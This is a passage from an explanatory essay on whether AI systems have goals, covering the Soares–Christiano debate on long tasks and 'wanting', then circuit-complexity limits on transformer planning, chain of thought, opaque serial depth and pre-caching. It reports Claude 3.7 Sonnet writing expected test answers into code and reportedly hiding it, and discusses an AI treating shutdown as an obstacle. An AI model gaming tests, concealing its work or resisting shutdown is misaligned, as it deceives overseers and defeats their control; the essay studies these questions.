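The network may also plan less than this argument suggests, because it can lower its loss a good deal with rough guesses. Like LeCun, Andreas holds that a network of fixed depth cannot in general match a planning algorithm's open-ended search, and he adds that writing out the intermediate steps uses up space in the context window. A character can therefore have a goal that takes years of careful planning even if the network writing it cannot work out the plan.

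## The view that completing long tasks is already a form of wanting

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, judges wanting only by what a system reliably brings about. His test applies whether a goal belongs to a network or to a character. In 2023, some people noted that language models showed few signs of wanting anything and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares (2023) replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that the two observations were "more-or-less the same fact". He expected AI that got better at long tasks to behave more as if it wanted things.

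### Returning to the target

Soares uses wanting "in the behaviorist sense" to mean the same thing as the behavioural definition of goal pursuit, which makes no claim about feelings or internal structure. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky still used the word this way in *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

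Soares argues that long tasks in the real world run into surprises, and that a system that pursued a different target after each one would rarely finish. A system that finishes reliably must therefore keep returning to the same target, which is wanting by his definition. He admits that the point seems almost tautological to him.

Soares had argued in an earlier comment that one way out, writing a complete plan in advance and then carrying it out, is usually impossible. Suppose a biologist needs to run 20 experiments, each with three possible results, and each result calls for a different next step. A complete plan would have to cover about 3.5 billion sequences of results, but a biologist who waits for each result has to interpret only 20. For tasks like this, something has to keep reasoning during the work.

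The length of a task matters less here than the variety of surprises in it. As one commenter pointed out, autopilots and assembly lines also automate long tasks. An autopilot can hold a course for ten hours with simple feedback because the same few disturbances recur.

In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between wanting an outcome and following a script with a story from the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. A digger wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches while she was inside, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. He repeated this forty times with the same result. In another colony, a wasp gave up the inspection after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. This second wasp's behaviour is closer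 to wanting the cricket in the burrow.

It is hard to know in advance which tasks a script could handle. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* that curing Alzheimer's might take only good intuitions about drugs, though they think curing ageing would take a dogged, strategic system. Their argument is therefore strongest for tasks that no AI has yet completed.

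Soares also claims that the target doesn't have to be the one that developers trained for or users asked for. This is the alarming part of the post, but it does not follow from the definition, and he says he offers "even less argument" for it. Evolution favoured humans who had many descendants, but it gave them a taste for good food, warmth and admiring friends, and they went on to invent birth control. An AI that had a similarly mismatched target and was good at getting past obstacles might treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle.

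### Wanting what the prompt asks for

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, objected in the comments. Suppose a system can reliably tell its user which action would produce the most of some outcome, X. If the user asks again after every surprise and carries out the answers, X will come about despite the obstacles. But the same system would work just as well for another outcome, Y. A company could use it to cut electricity bills in the morning and fill a warehouse in the afternoon. The system may only be skilled at working out what actions lead to.

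Christiano accepts that this arrangement meets Soares's definition, but he objects that arguments about AI risk need a stronger kind of wanting, one that people cannot control or test, whereas anyone can redirect this system with a new prompt. He thinks Soares's argument is persuasive mostly because Soares switches between the two meanings, first counting any AI that completes a long task as wanting to complete it, and then assuming that an AI that wants something will undermine safety measures.

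He also thought Soares should already have been changing his mind, since models were getting better at long tasks without showing the worrying kind of desire. He asked for an example of a task that AI could not do without that desire. Soares had mentioned a long series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. But a writer can decide on an event, note it and then drop hints about it, and none of those steps seems to require much wanting.

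Christiano expects more capable systems to be more likely to have goals. In his view, a system that earns high reward in many situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something correlated with it. Training on rewards would then be the cause of these goals, and long tasks would have no special role.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, defended much of Soares's position. He regards wanting as a spectrum. In his view, a suitably trained and prompted model in a scaffold such as AutoGPT, an early program that ran language models in a loop, already wants things, though it is not as far along the spectrum as a human. He would keep the question of whether people can see and control those wants out of the definition, since a dog on a lead still wants to chase the squirrel. Kokotajlo agreed that an AI would be "super safe" if it wanted only what its prompt asked for and people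 could read its reasoning. But he would still say that it wants something, and researchers could then ask whether its wants would stay visible and controllable as it became more capable.

Kokotajlo has the stronger argument about the word "wanting", but Christiano is right that wanting in this sense implies much less danger. They disagreed little on the facts about the models of 2023. Kokotajlo agreed that these models did not seem to have preferences that stayed coherent over time, unless a prompt or scaffold was meant to give them some.

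Another commenter tried to turn the dispute into a bet. He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that readers preferred to a randomly chosen bookshop novel at least half the time. If that happened, he was 85% confident that models as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. A reply pointed out that the disagreement was almost entirely about how to define "tool-like". Without a test for that, the quality of the novels could not have settled the dispute.

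Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, compared a scaffolded model to a short-sighted employee whose manager directs each day's work toward a long-term goal. Since people wrote the scaffold and could read the model's intermediate goals, he saw little reason to expect hidden objectives in the agents of 2023. But he added that this reasoning would no longer hold if most of an agent's ability came to depend on large amounts of reinforcement learning. Developers have since used much more of it, so his description may not apply to the agents of 2026.

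### A predictor can write an agent

The manager in that comparison doesn't have to be a person. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac (2022) imagines a very capable text predictor with no desires, no memory and no ability to plan beyond a single forward pass. Its user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it replies with a short program that prompts a language model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

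The predictor can give this answer just by recognising that such a program would probably work and that a helpful expert might suggest it, without wanting paperclips or wanting to become an agent. It doesn't know how its user runs it, so it makes up a plausible name for the command that calls the model. But the program has a stated goal and a loop for pursuing it. If the user runs it, the combined system might meet the behavioural definition of wanting even though the predictor alone does not.

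In the rest of the story, the program either crashes, places many unwanted orders or grows into a swarm of programs that improve one another. The last outcome requires many things to go right, including code that keeps running despite its own errors, and Veedrac offers no evidence of how likely it is. One critical commenter objected that the essay presents a high-level intuition as an argument. The modest part of the story is much easier to believe, because a loop that calls a language model takes only a few lines of code.

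Veedrac concludes that the agent need not be the clever part of a system, since a few crude scripts are enough if they keep calling a capable model. This makes the network's lack of goals less reassuring, but the lack still matters. In one version of the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it, and nothing more happens, whereas an agent that wanted the paperclips would have had a reason to change the user's mind.

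### Lasting goals and hidden goals

The debate conflates three claims: that an AI able to complete long tasks must want things in the behavioural sense, that the wanting outlasts the task, and that the AI hides it from its users. Soares's argument supports only the first, which is close to true by definition for tasks with enough varied surprises.

An agent's goal is assigned if it begins and ends with the task. The agent has a lasting goal of its own if it keeps favouring the same outcome after the prompt changes or the session ends. Two agents working to make a website faster might both ask for more servers. If their user then tells them to stop and proofread a report, one might drop the subject of servers while the other keeps finding reasons to request them. Both could have behaved identically during the website task, so success at a long task doesn't show which kind of goal an agent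 has.

A model that remembers nothing between sessions can still have a lasting goal, but only if training has built the goal into its weights, so that it reappears in every session, or the scaffold has stored it in notes.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that current systems have long-horizon goals. He contrasts the drives of evolved creatures, which stay the same in every context, with the narrow, context-dependent targets of AI systems. He also notes that a language model does nothing until someone prompts it. That is true, but it doesn't show what the model would favour once someone runs it. Eric Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) gives a better reason for doubt. Every animal descends from an unbroken line of organisms that kept themselves alive, whereas developers select a network's parameters for how well they perform on tasks. So there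 is no reason to assume that AI will have an animal's drive to survive.

Other tendencies might last, however. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* that companies have already retrained models that seemed lazy, and that useful work is hard to separate from perseverance. A liking for hot meals helped early humans almost every day. By the same logic, training on thousands of tasks should be more likely to instil a tendency that helps in nearly all of them, such as getting past barriers or satisfying whatever check decides the reward, than a lasting wish to fix one particular bug. This fits Christiano's prediction about reward, but it is a conjecture about training and does not follow from Soares's definition.

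An AI with a lasting goal would not necessarily resist its users. Steven Byrnes, who reviewed Soares's post in December 2024, pointed out that an AI could want both to finish a long job and to act with integrity, and that the desire for integrity could outweigh the other when they conflict.

Hiding something is also different from having a goal that outlasts a task. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed software tests by writing the expected answers into its code. According to users, it also hid some of this code in other files. All of this could have served a goal that ended with the task. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, they mention that ChatGPT will often steer a dirty joke away from the swear word that should end it, because its training discouraged swearing. This tendency persists across conversations,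 though nobody has hidden it.

### The factual points in dispute

Once the differences over definitions are set aside, the sceptics, the people who attribute goals to characters, and Soares and his allies still disagree about six matters of fact:

1. How much planning fits into one forward pass, and how much a chain of thought adds. LeCun sees no real search in a bare language model. The character view needs enough planning to produce a convincing planner, while Soares needs only a complete system that can plan again after a surprise.
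2. Whether next-token training teaches a model to look ahead. Sutton thinks imitation gives it nothing to aim at, and Andreas thinks it teaches a model to infer what writers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares expect very good prediction to require internal parts that steer, if only to direct the model's own attention.
3. Whether small errors add up until long tasks fail, as LeCun argues. A system as good at removing obstacles as Soares describes should be able to treat its own mistakes as obstacles too.
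4. Whether tools and notes can carry a goal across many steps, and whether agents keep to it. A character's goal might change with the text around it, whereas Kokotajlo expects future systems to move further along the spectrum of wanting. Measurements of how long a task agents can complete bear on this, but cannot show whether a goal outlasts its task.
5. What reinforcement learning adds. Sutton considers reward essential to having a goal at all. Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly refines a character that the network could already play, and Christiano thinks high reward across many situations makes a desire for reward more likely.
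6. Which architectural features long-horizon goals need. LeCun wants a world model with explicit search, and Sutton wants weights that keep learning during use. Soares's definition applies to any design that gets the task done.

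## How much planning fits in one pass, and what chain of thought adds

LeCun objects that a language model performs a constant number of steps before it answers, and Andreas argues that a network of fixed depth cannot match an open-ended search. Complexity theorists have made this objection precise by treating a forward pass as a circuit and asking which problems it can solve for inputs of any length. They found that one pass can do many computations in parallel but handles problems that need many sequential steps poorly. Writing down intermediate results removes most of this limit, but the model then needs a new pass for every token it writes.

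### A pass as a shallow circuit

In this field, a circuit is a network of simple gates through which ones and zeros flow in one direction. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. A circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work simultaneously, so depth measures how long the calculation would take with unlimited parallel hardware.

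A problem belongs to the class TC0 if circuits made of these four gates can solve it at a depth that stays constant as the input grows. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. One such problem is working out which side of a coin ends up on top after a list of 1,000 instructions, each of which either turns the coin over or leaves it alone. The answer depends only on whether the number of turns is odd or even, and majority gates can count the turns. A list twice as long needs more gates but not a deeper circuit.

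Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that circuits suit transformers better than the older theory of grammars, because a transformer processes symbols in parallel through a fixed number of layers instead of reading them one by one. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) build on earlier proofs, some of them their own, that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in TC0, whatever its weights. Those proofs assume a constant number of layers and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which is just enough to number the input's positions.

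Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits per number. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) also use fixed precision and get a tighter limit, the class AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates.

### A long list of shuffles

Another problem is to work out the final order of five objects in a row, A B C D E, after a given list of shuffles. If the first shuffle swaps the two leftmost objects, the row becomes B A C D E. If the next moves the last object to the front, it becomes E B A C D. Doing the same two shuffles in reverse order gives A E B C D, so counting how often each shuffle occurs is not enough here, although it was for the coin.

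Going through the list in order takes one step per shuffle, and each step depends on the one before. A faster method is possible because any two consecutive shuffles are equivalent to a single shuffle. A network can merge the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at the same time, and then keep merging the results in pairs until one shuffle remains. Eight shuffles take three rounds, 1,000 take ten, and a million take twenty.

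The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, but the network has a fixed number of layers. A network with enough layers for ten rounds can merge at most 1,024 shuffles. Nobody knows a method for five objects that needs only a constant number of rounds, and most theorists think there isn't one. Five is the smallest number of objects with this problem, because shuffles of four or fewer break down into parts that counting can handle.

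A model that can write down intermediate results can apply the shuffles one at a time, writing the new order after each, instead of using the clever method. Each pass has to find the latest order and the next shuffle and combine them, which is no harder at the five-thousandth shuffle than at the fifth. The number of dependent steps therefore grows with the length of the text, while the depth of each pass stays the same.

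Li and colleagues tested this by training transformers on the shuffles and on three other problems: adding numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, squaring a number repeatedly, and working out the output of a circuit. One layer was enough for the simplest version of the clock problem, which is the same as the coin problem. On the shuffles, the squaring and the circuits, transformers that had to answer directly either needed many layers or failed. With written steps, the transformers succeeded once they had more than a small minimum number of layers.

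### The conjectures behind the limits

No one has proved that the shuffles lie outside TC0. The claim depends on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. The shuffles are in NC1 because they can be merged in pairs. They are also among the hardest problems in NC1, so a constant-depth method for them would give one for every other problem in the class.

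Merrill and Sabharwal list similar conditions for other problems. A single pass cannot always determine whether a driver can get from one place to another on a map of one-way streets unless TC0 equals NL, the class of problems that a machine able to guess can solve with very little memory. It also cannot solve every system of linear equations unless TC0 equals P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length).

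Most theorists believe these classes differ, but a proof still seems far off. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a result about circuits that build polynomials by addition and multiplication. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow ranks it as the field's most important result of the year so far. But he says it gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, since circuits that do algebra may be much weaker than circuits that work on bits.

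For models with fixed precision, the limit on shuffles doesn't depend on a conjecture, because theorists have proved that shuffles of five objects lie outside AC0. No matter how many layers such a model has, some lists of shuffles are too long for it to always get right in one pass.

### From a few written steps to many

How much writing helps depends on how much of it there is. Merrill and Sabharwal compare a transformer that writes $t(n)$ tokens for an input of length $n$ with a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they prove that

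$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{TIME}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

where $\mathsf{TIME}$ stands for the problems that the machine can solve in a given number of steps and $\mathsf{CoT}$ for those that some transformer can solve with a given number of written tokens. So each written token is worth at least one step of the machine.

| Written tokens | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can solve |
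|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | At most the class L, for which a computer needs memory for only a few positions in the input |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading, including the shuffles |
| Quadratic | About a million | Also whether one-way streets connect two places |
| Polynomial | Any fixed power of 1,000 | Exactly the class P |

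A logarithmic number of chain-of-thought steps adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete problem for which it would help, and Li and colleagues prove that models with fixed precision stay within AC0 even with these steps. A linear number of steps adds much more. For the shuffles, the machine in the third row needs 120 states, one for each possible order of five objects. The transformer writes down the current state after each shuffle.

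With polynomially many steps, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. It can't solve any others because each pass takes polynomial time, so a polynomial number of passes does too. It can solve every problem in P by simulating a polynomial-time Turing machine for that problem, one step per token. The transformer has no tape, but its text records every symbol the machine has written and every move it has made. It recovers the symbol on the current square by attending to the machine's last visit there.

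This requires the network to match numbers exactly across the text, which is awkward because attention computes averages. The number of a square is therefore stored as a fraction whose denominator depends on the position in the text. Square 3 is 3/12 at token 12 and 3/20 at token 20. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by combining the fraction $x$ with a second number $y$, which is 1/12 at token 12 and 1/20 at token 20, and scaling the vector $(x, y, -x, -y)$ to length one. Both versions of square 3 then become the same vector, and the dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if the squares match.

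The solution works in theory, but it depends on very small numerical differences. For squares 3 and 4 the product is 0.997. For squares 300 and 301 it is about 0.99999999994, which rounds to 1 in 16-bit precision. The proof therefore needs precision that grows with the length of the text, attention that picks out the exact maximum, and a slight change to how transformers normalise their vectors.

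Li and colleagues need only fixed precision, but they let the vectors grow with the length of the input. They prove that $T$ written steps are enough to solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve. Polynomially many steps are therefore enough for every problem in P/poly, a class that strictly contains P. This is compatible with Merrill and Sabharwal's result because they use one set of weights for all input lengths, while Li and colleagues allow a different set for each length. Those weights can encode facts about each length that no single algorithm could compute.

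A polynomial number of tokens can still be too expensive to generate, and Merrill and Sabharwal call that many passes through a large model "likely intractable in practice". With a budget of 100,000 tokens, a method that needs one token per item can handle 100,000 items, but a method that needs n² tokens for n items can handle only 316.

### Opaque serial depth

Complexity classes ignore constants, so they don't distinguish a model with 28 layers from one with 100. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure that does, called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations a model can carry out without passing through anything a person can read. In an ordinary transformer, people can read the tokens but not the vectors between them, so opaque serial depth is essentially the depth of one pass.

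They define the depth of a network that computes a function $f$ as

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \mathrm{length}(P)$$

where $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f$ and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. They take the minimum because the same function may have a shallower circuit than the network's own layout suggests. They also exclude circuits that are vastly larger than the network, since a gigantic table with the right output for every possible input would otherwise count as a way to compute $f$.

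Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count operations along the network's own layout, which gives an upper bound. Adding or multiplying two numbers, taking the larger of two, or applying a function to one counts as one operation. Adding four numbers counts as two, because the circuit can add them in pairs and then add the results, and adding 2,048 numbers counts as eleven.

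Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer needs two operations (a multiplication and an activation function), the second needs four (a multiplication, two rounds of addition and an activation function), and the output needs three (a multiplication and two rounds of addition), for a total of nine.

Counting Google's Gemma 3 models in the same way, with the longest text each can take, gives upper bounds of 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. For the largest model and a text of $T$ tokens, the formula is

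$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

so doubling the length of the text adds only 20. A longer prompt gives the model more to work with in parallel but hardly lengthens the chain of dependent steps.

The figure of 11,662 counts elementary arithmetic operations, much of which is adding up long lists of numbers, not thoughts or moves in a plan. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, the whole chain can contain up to about 11.7 million operations, but no more than 11,662 in a row without a readable token. The cache of keys and values does not remove this limit, because hidden results passed to later tokens through it still cannot return to a lower layer.

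All of this assumes that people can understand the reasoning by reading the tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for models that learned to write from human text, but that much more training for correct answers could weaken it. If the written steps became unreadable, the opaque depth would be far larger, as it would in designs that pass hidden vectors from one step to the next.

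Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect the measure to planning through Markov decision processes, a standard model of acting under uncertainty. Such a process has a set of states, actions to choose from in each state, a reward for each action, and a probability for each state that might come next. With $k$ steps left, the value of being in state $s$ is

$$V_k(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s') \Big]$$

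where $r$ is the reward and $p$ the probability of each next state $s'$. Suppose a courier has to choose between a ferry that sometimes breaks down and a bridge that sometimes closes. She needs to know how good each place she might end up in is, and that depends on the best choices available from there. The calculation runs backwards from the deadline, one step at a time.

Merging steps in pairs shortened the shuffles, but it doesn't seem to work for planning, because each step picks the best action and averages over chance, and nobody has found a compact way to summarise two such steps as one. Theorists widely believe that circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve this planning problem in general, although an ordinary computer can solve it in polynomial time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

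We can't tell from their bound how much planning is too much for one pass. With ten states and four actions, one backward step takes about eight operations: a multiplication, four rounds of addition for the average, one more addition for the reward, and two rounds to pick the best action. By that count, 11,662 operations would be enough for more than 1,400 steps. But Gemma's operations are arranged in fixed layers, and a backward step would probably take at least one whole layer, so one pass would fit dozens of steps at most.

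### Answers without written steps

Measurements on real models give a better idea of how much planning fits in one pass. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) gave three open models five standard tests, prompting them once to answer directly and once to reason in writing first. GSM8K contains school word problems that take two to eight steps, and MATH contains harder problems. MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, and HumanEval asks for short Python programs. Each cell shows the percentage correct without written reasoning, then with it.

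| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23 → 91 | 14 → 74 | 40 → 94 |
| MATH | 17 → 84 | 5 → 63 | 32 → 87 |
| MMLU | 74 → 79 | 69 → 71 | 82 → 84 |
| ARC-Challenge | 91 → 91 | 82 → 86 | 95 → 95 |
| HumanEval | 74 → 46 | 52 → 61 | 62 → 85 |

Writing out the steps made a very large difference in maths and almost none in tests of knowledge. Accuracy without written steps fell steadily as problems required more steps in sequence, while accuracy with them stayed roughly level. We would expect this if a model's depth limits how many sequential steps it can do in one pass.

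It is not proof, though. Kurtulush assigns GSM8K and MATH to the hardest problems in P, but that class is defined for inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply to problems with at most eight steps. When another language model sorted the individual questions by type, it often disagreed with the labels Kurtulush gave the tests. The models may also have seen the multiple-choice questions during training. Depth also does not easily explain the programming results, since writing out its reasoning first lowered the smallest model's score by 29 points, and without that step it beat the model with 32 billion parameters.

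These models have also had plenty of practice at solving maths problems in writing, so being asked for only the answer might be unfamiliar. An older experiment that Kurtulush cites makes unfamiliarity less likely to be the whole explanation. Cobbe and colleagues, who created GSM8K, trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only final answers, and it solved 5.2% of the problems, compared with 20.6% when they trained it to write out its steps.

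Models fail in a different way on a much simpler task. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one or two trillion tokens. One test gives the birth years of three people (Ann was born in 1987, for example) and then matches three other people to them by birth year (Bob was born in the same year as Ann). The model has to complete a sentence giving Bob's birth year without writing any intermediate steps, so it must look up Bob to find Ann, and then Ann to find 1987.

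Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time, and no model reliably did better. The 8-billion-parameter transformers came closest, at about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. All the models had finished next-token training and received no further training.

The limits of TC0 do not explain this failure. The largest transformers in the study had 32 layers, far more than two lookups require, so suitable weights almost certainly exist, but training on a trillion tokens did not find them. Allen-Zhu recommends putting simple examples of reasoning into the training text from an early stage, because later training tends to sharpen existing skills and seldom adds missing ones.

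Neither study tested the frontier models of late 2026, so these results do not establish what those models can do. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn the two-step lookup, but presumes that a model just large enough to do so would still fail at three steps. In Kurtulush's tests, the larger Qwen model solved 40% of the GSM8K problems directly, and the smaller one solved 23%. Larger models therefore seem able to do more reasoning without writing it out, and a claim that models cannot do some task in one pass may soon be out of date.

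### What the theorems leave open

The theorems are about inputs that grow without limit, and real prompts may be nowhere near long enough for them to matter. Kurtulush gives an extreme example. In 2024 Chen, Peng and Wu proved, without relying on any conjecture, that a transformer with $L$ layers cannot apply $L$ functions one after another to a starting value if

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads in each layer, $d$ the size of a head, $p$ the bits of precision and $n$ the length of the prompt. For the smaller Qwen model, which has 28 layers, $Hdp$ is 57,344. The condition holds only for prompts so long that writing down the number of tokens would take more than $10^{34}$ digits. The prompts in Kurtulush's tests were a few hundred to a few thousand tokens long.

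If each layer could do one round of merging, a model with 32 layers could handle about four billion shuffles, far more than would fit in any current context window. Even tracking the coin is outside AC0, so a model with fixed precision must fail once the sequence is long enough, but a single layer was enough in the experiments by Li and colleagues. When a current model loses track of a few dozen shuffles, it probably has enough layers but never learned to merge the shuffles during training.

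The theorems about chain of thought show only that suitable weights exist, so a trained model might still make a mistake early in a long chain of steps. Many planning problems, such as finding the shortest route through a long list of cities, also probably lie outside P. If so, no chain of thought of polynomial length can guarantee the best plan, but ordinary computers face the same limit and people still use them for such problems.

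They get by with good-enough plans, which can need much less depth than perfect ones. In a Markov decision process, a planner often discounts later rewards, for example by giving each step 90% of the weight of the one before. Everything more than 44 steps ahead then makes up less than 1% of the total weight, and a planner that ignores it will usually choose well. If each step counts half as much as the one before, seven steps are enough. The theorems, by contrast, are about exact answers to every possible input, including the hardest.

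A model may need hardly any depth to produce a plan it already knows. The steps for putting a website online, for example, appear in thousands of tutorials, so recalling them is closer to a lookup than to a search. A fluent plan from a single pass is therefore poor evidence that the model worked anything out. A depth limit doesn't rule out a recalled plan, however many steps it has, and matters most for plans that are both long and new.

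An agent can also plan only a step or two ahead, act, read the result and plan again, so each pass does only a small part of the work. This is how Soares's biologist gets through 20 experiments. It works less well when an early action can't be undone. An agent that deletes a backup to free up disk space may not learn until 200 steps later that it needed the backup, and by then it can't recover the files.

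## Whether training on the next token teaches a model to look ahead

An agent that keeps a backup because it may need the files 200 steps later is looking ahead. Next-token training can reward looking ahead in two ways, even though it scores each prediction against a single token. First, the next token sometimes depends on what the writer was about to say. People write "an" because they have already chosen "accountant", so a model that guesses the noun will predict the article better. Second, the losses on later tokens also train the computation at earlier positions.

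During training, a model can only anticipate later words, because the text already exists. But when it generates text, predicting "accountant" can lead it to write "an", which makes "accountant" more likely to follow.

### How later losses reach earlier positions

Attention lets the network use, at position 50, keys and values it computed at position 10, so the loss at position 50 depends partly on that earlier computation. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, analyze how this affects training. They first suppose the network has a separate copy of its weights at each position, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_n$, and write $\ell_j$ for the expected loss on the prediction at position $j$. Because a mask hides later positions, $\ell_j$ depends only on the copies $\theta_1$ to $\theta_j$.

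In a real transformer all the copies are the same $\theta$. The gradient, which tells the training procedure how to adjust each weight, therefore adds up the effect of every copy on every loss:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

A text with three positions has six such terms. In three of them $i = j$, and the term improves a prediction by changing the computation at the same position. The other three are the effect of position 1 on the losses at positions 2 and 3, and the effect of position 2 on the loss at position 3. Wu and colleagues call these the off-diagonal terms. They can push the network to compute something at position 1 that is useless there but helps at position 3. A text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 terms with $i = j$ and 499,500 off-diagonal terms, although many of the off-diagonal terms may be tiny.

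The formula shows that next-token training can reward a model for preparing for later tokens, but not that models learn to do so. Researchers had already found that a model's activations often contain information about later tokens, and Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. Under pre-caching, the network computes something because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the current prediction. In "17 × 24, which Ada worked out by hand, is 408", it might compute the product as soon as it reads "24", although the next token is only a comma. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the network computes only what helps with the next token, and some of this happens to be useful later. It might recognise Ada as a woman's name to predict the next few words, and a later position could use this to predict "she".

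### Training without the later losses

To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues trained some models without the off-diagonal terms. This myopic training optimizes the computation at each position only for that position's own prediction, though the model can still use what it computed at earlier positions. The myopia gap is how much higher the myopic model's loss is than an ordinary model's. A large gap indicates pre-caching, while a small one means that breadcrumbs are nearly enough to match the ordinary model's performance.

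They first tried a task designed to need pre-caching. The input is a series of 64 random numbers $x_n$, each with a switch $z_n$ that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The model has to predict

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\, x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\, x_n$$

If the switch is off, the answer is the current number. If it is on, the answer is the sum of ten sines, one for each of the previous ten numbers. The sine of a number never helps with the prediction at that number's own position. But a two-layer model that computes one sine at each position in its first layer can add up ten of them in its second. A model that waits until the switch is on has to compute all ten at once, which is much harder for a network of that size.

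With $p$ at 0.1, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.016 and the myopic model 0.97. Always answering zero would give 1.26, so the myopic model had learned very little. The ordinary model's first layer contained the sine of the current number, as pre-caching predicts. With $p$ at 0.01, there is a 90% chance that a given sine will not be needed at any later position, yet the ordinary model computed the sines anyway and reached a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model.

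The result was different for ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages. The loss per token was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not see earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading the earlier text. In another test, a model could use all its computation for the current token while an ordinary model supplied the earlier activations. This lowered the loss by only 0.02, which suggests that GPT-2 sacrifices very little accuracy on the current token to help predict later ones.

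Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the effect of pre-caching grew with model size and was no longer negligible in the largest. They started from checkpoints with ordinary training because they did not have enough data to train the larger models from scratch. In both sets of experiments the passages were only 64 tokens long, so the tests could not detect preparation for anything further ahead.

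These results date from 2024, and even the largest model was small by current standards. They show that next-token training can teach a network to look ahead in a narrow sense, by doing computation that helps with later tokens. But when a network computes a product early, the product does not influence which words come before it, and we would want such influence before calling this planning.

### A simple task that prediction fails to teach

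A next-token predictor can in principle produce any text, because the probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) accept this but question whether training finds the right predictor. They devised a task that requires very little looking ahead and found that models trained in the usual way did no better than guessing.

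The task uses a path-star graph, in which several arms lead out from a start node. The model has to write the path that ends at a given goal. In this small instance, the start is 7 and the goal is 8:

```
        4 → 9 → 2
      ↗
    7 → 1 → 5 → 8   (goal)
      ↘
        3 → 6 → 0
```

The prompt lists the arrows in random order (5→8, 7→3, 4→9 and so on), followed by the start and the goal. The correct answer is 7 1 5 8. It is easy to find by tracing back from 8 to 5 and from 5 to 1, then writing the path forwards. The only choice is at the first step, where 7 leads to 4, 1 or 3.

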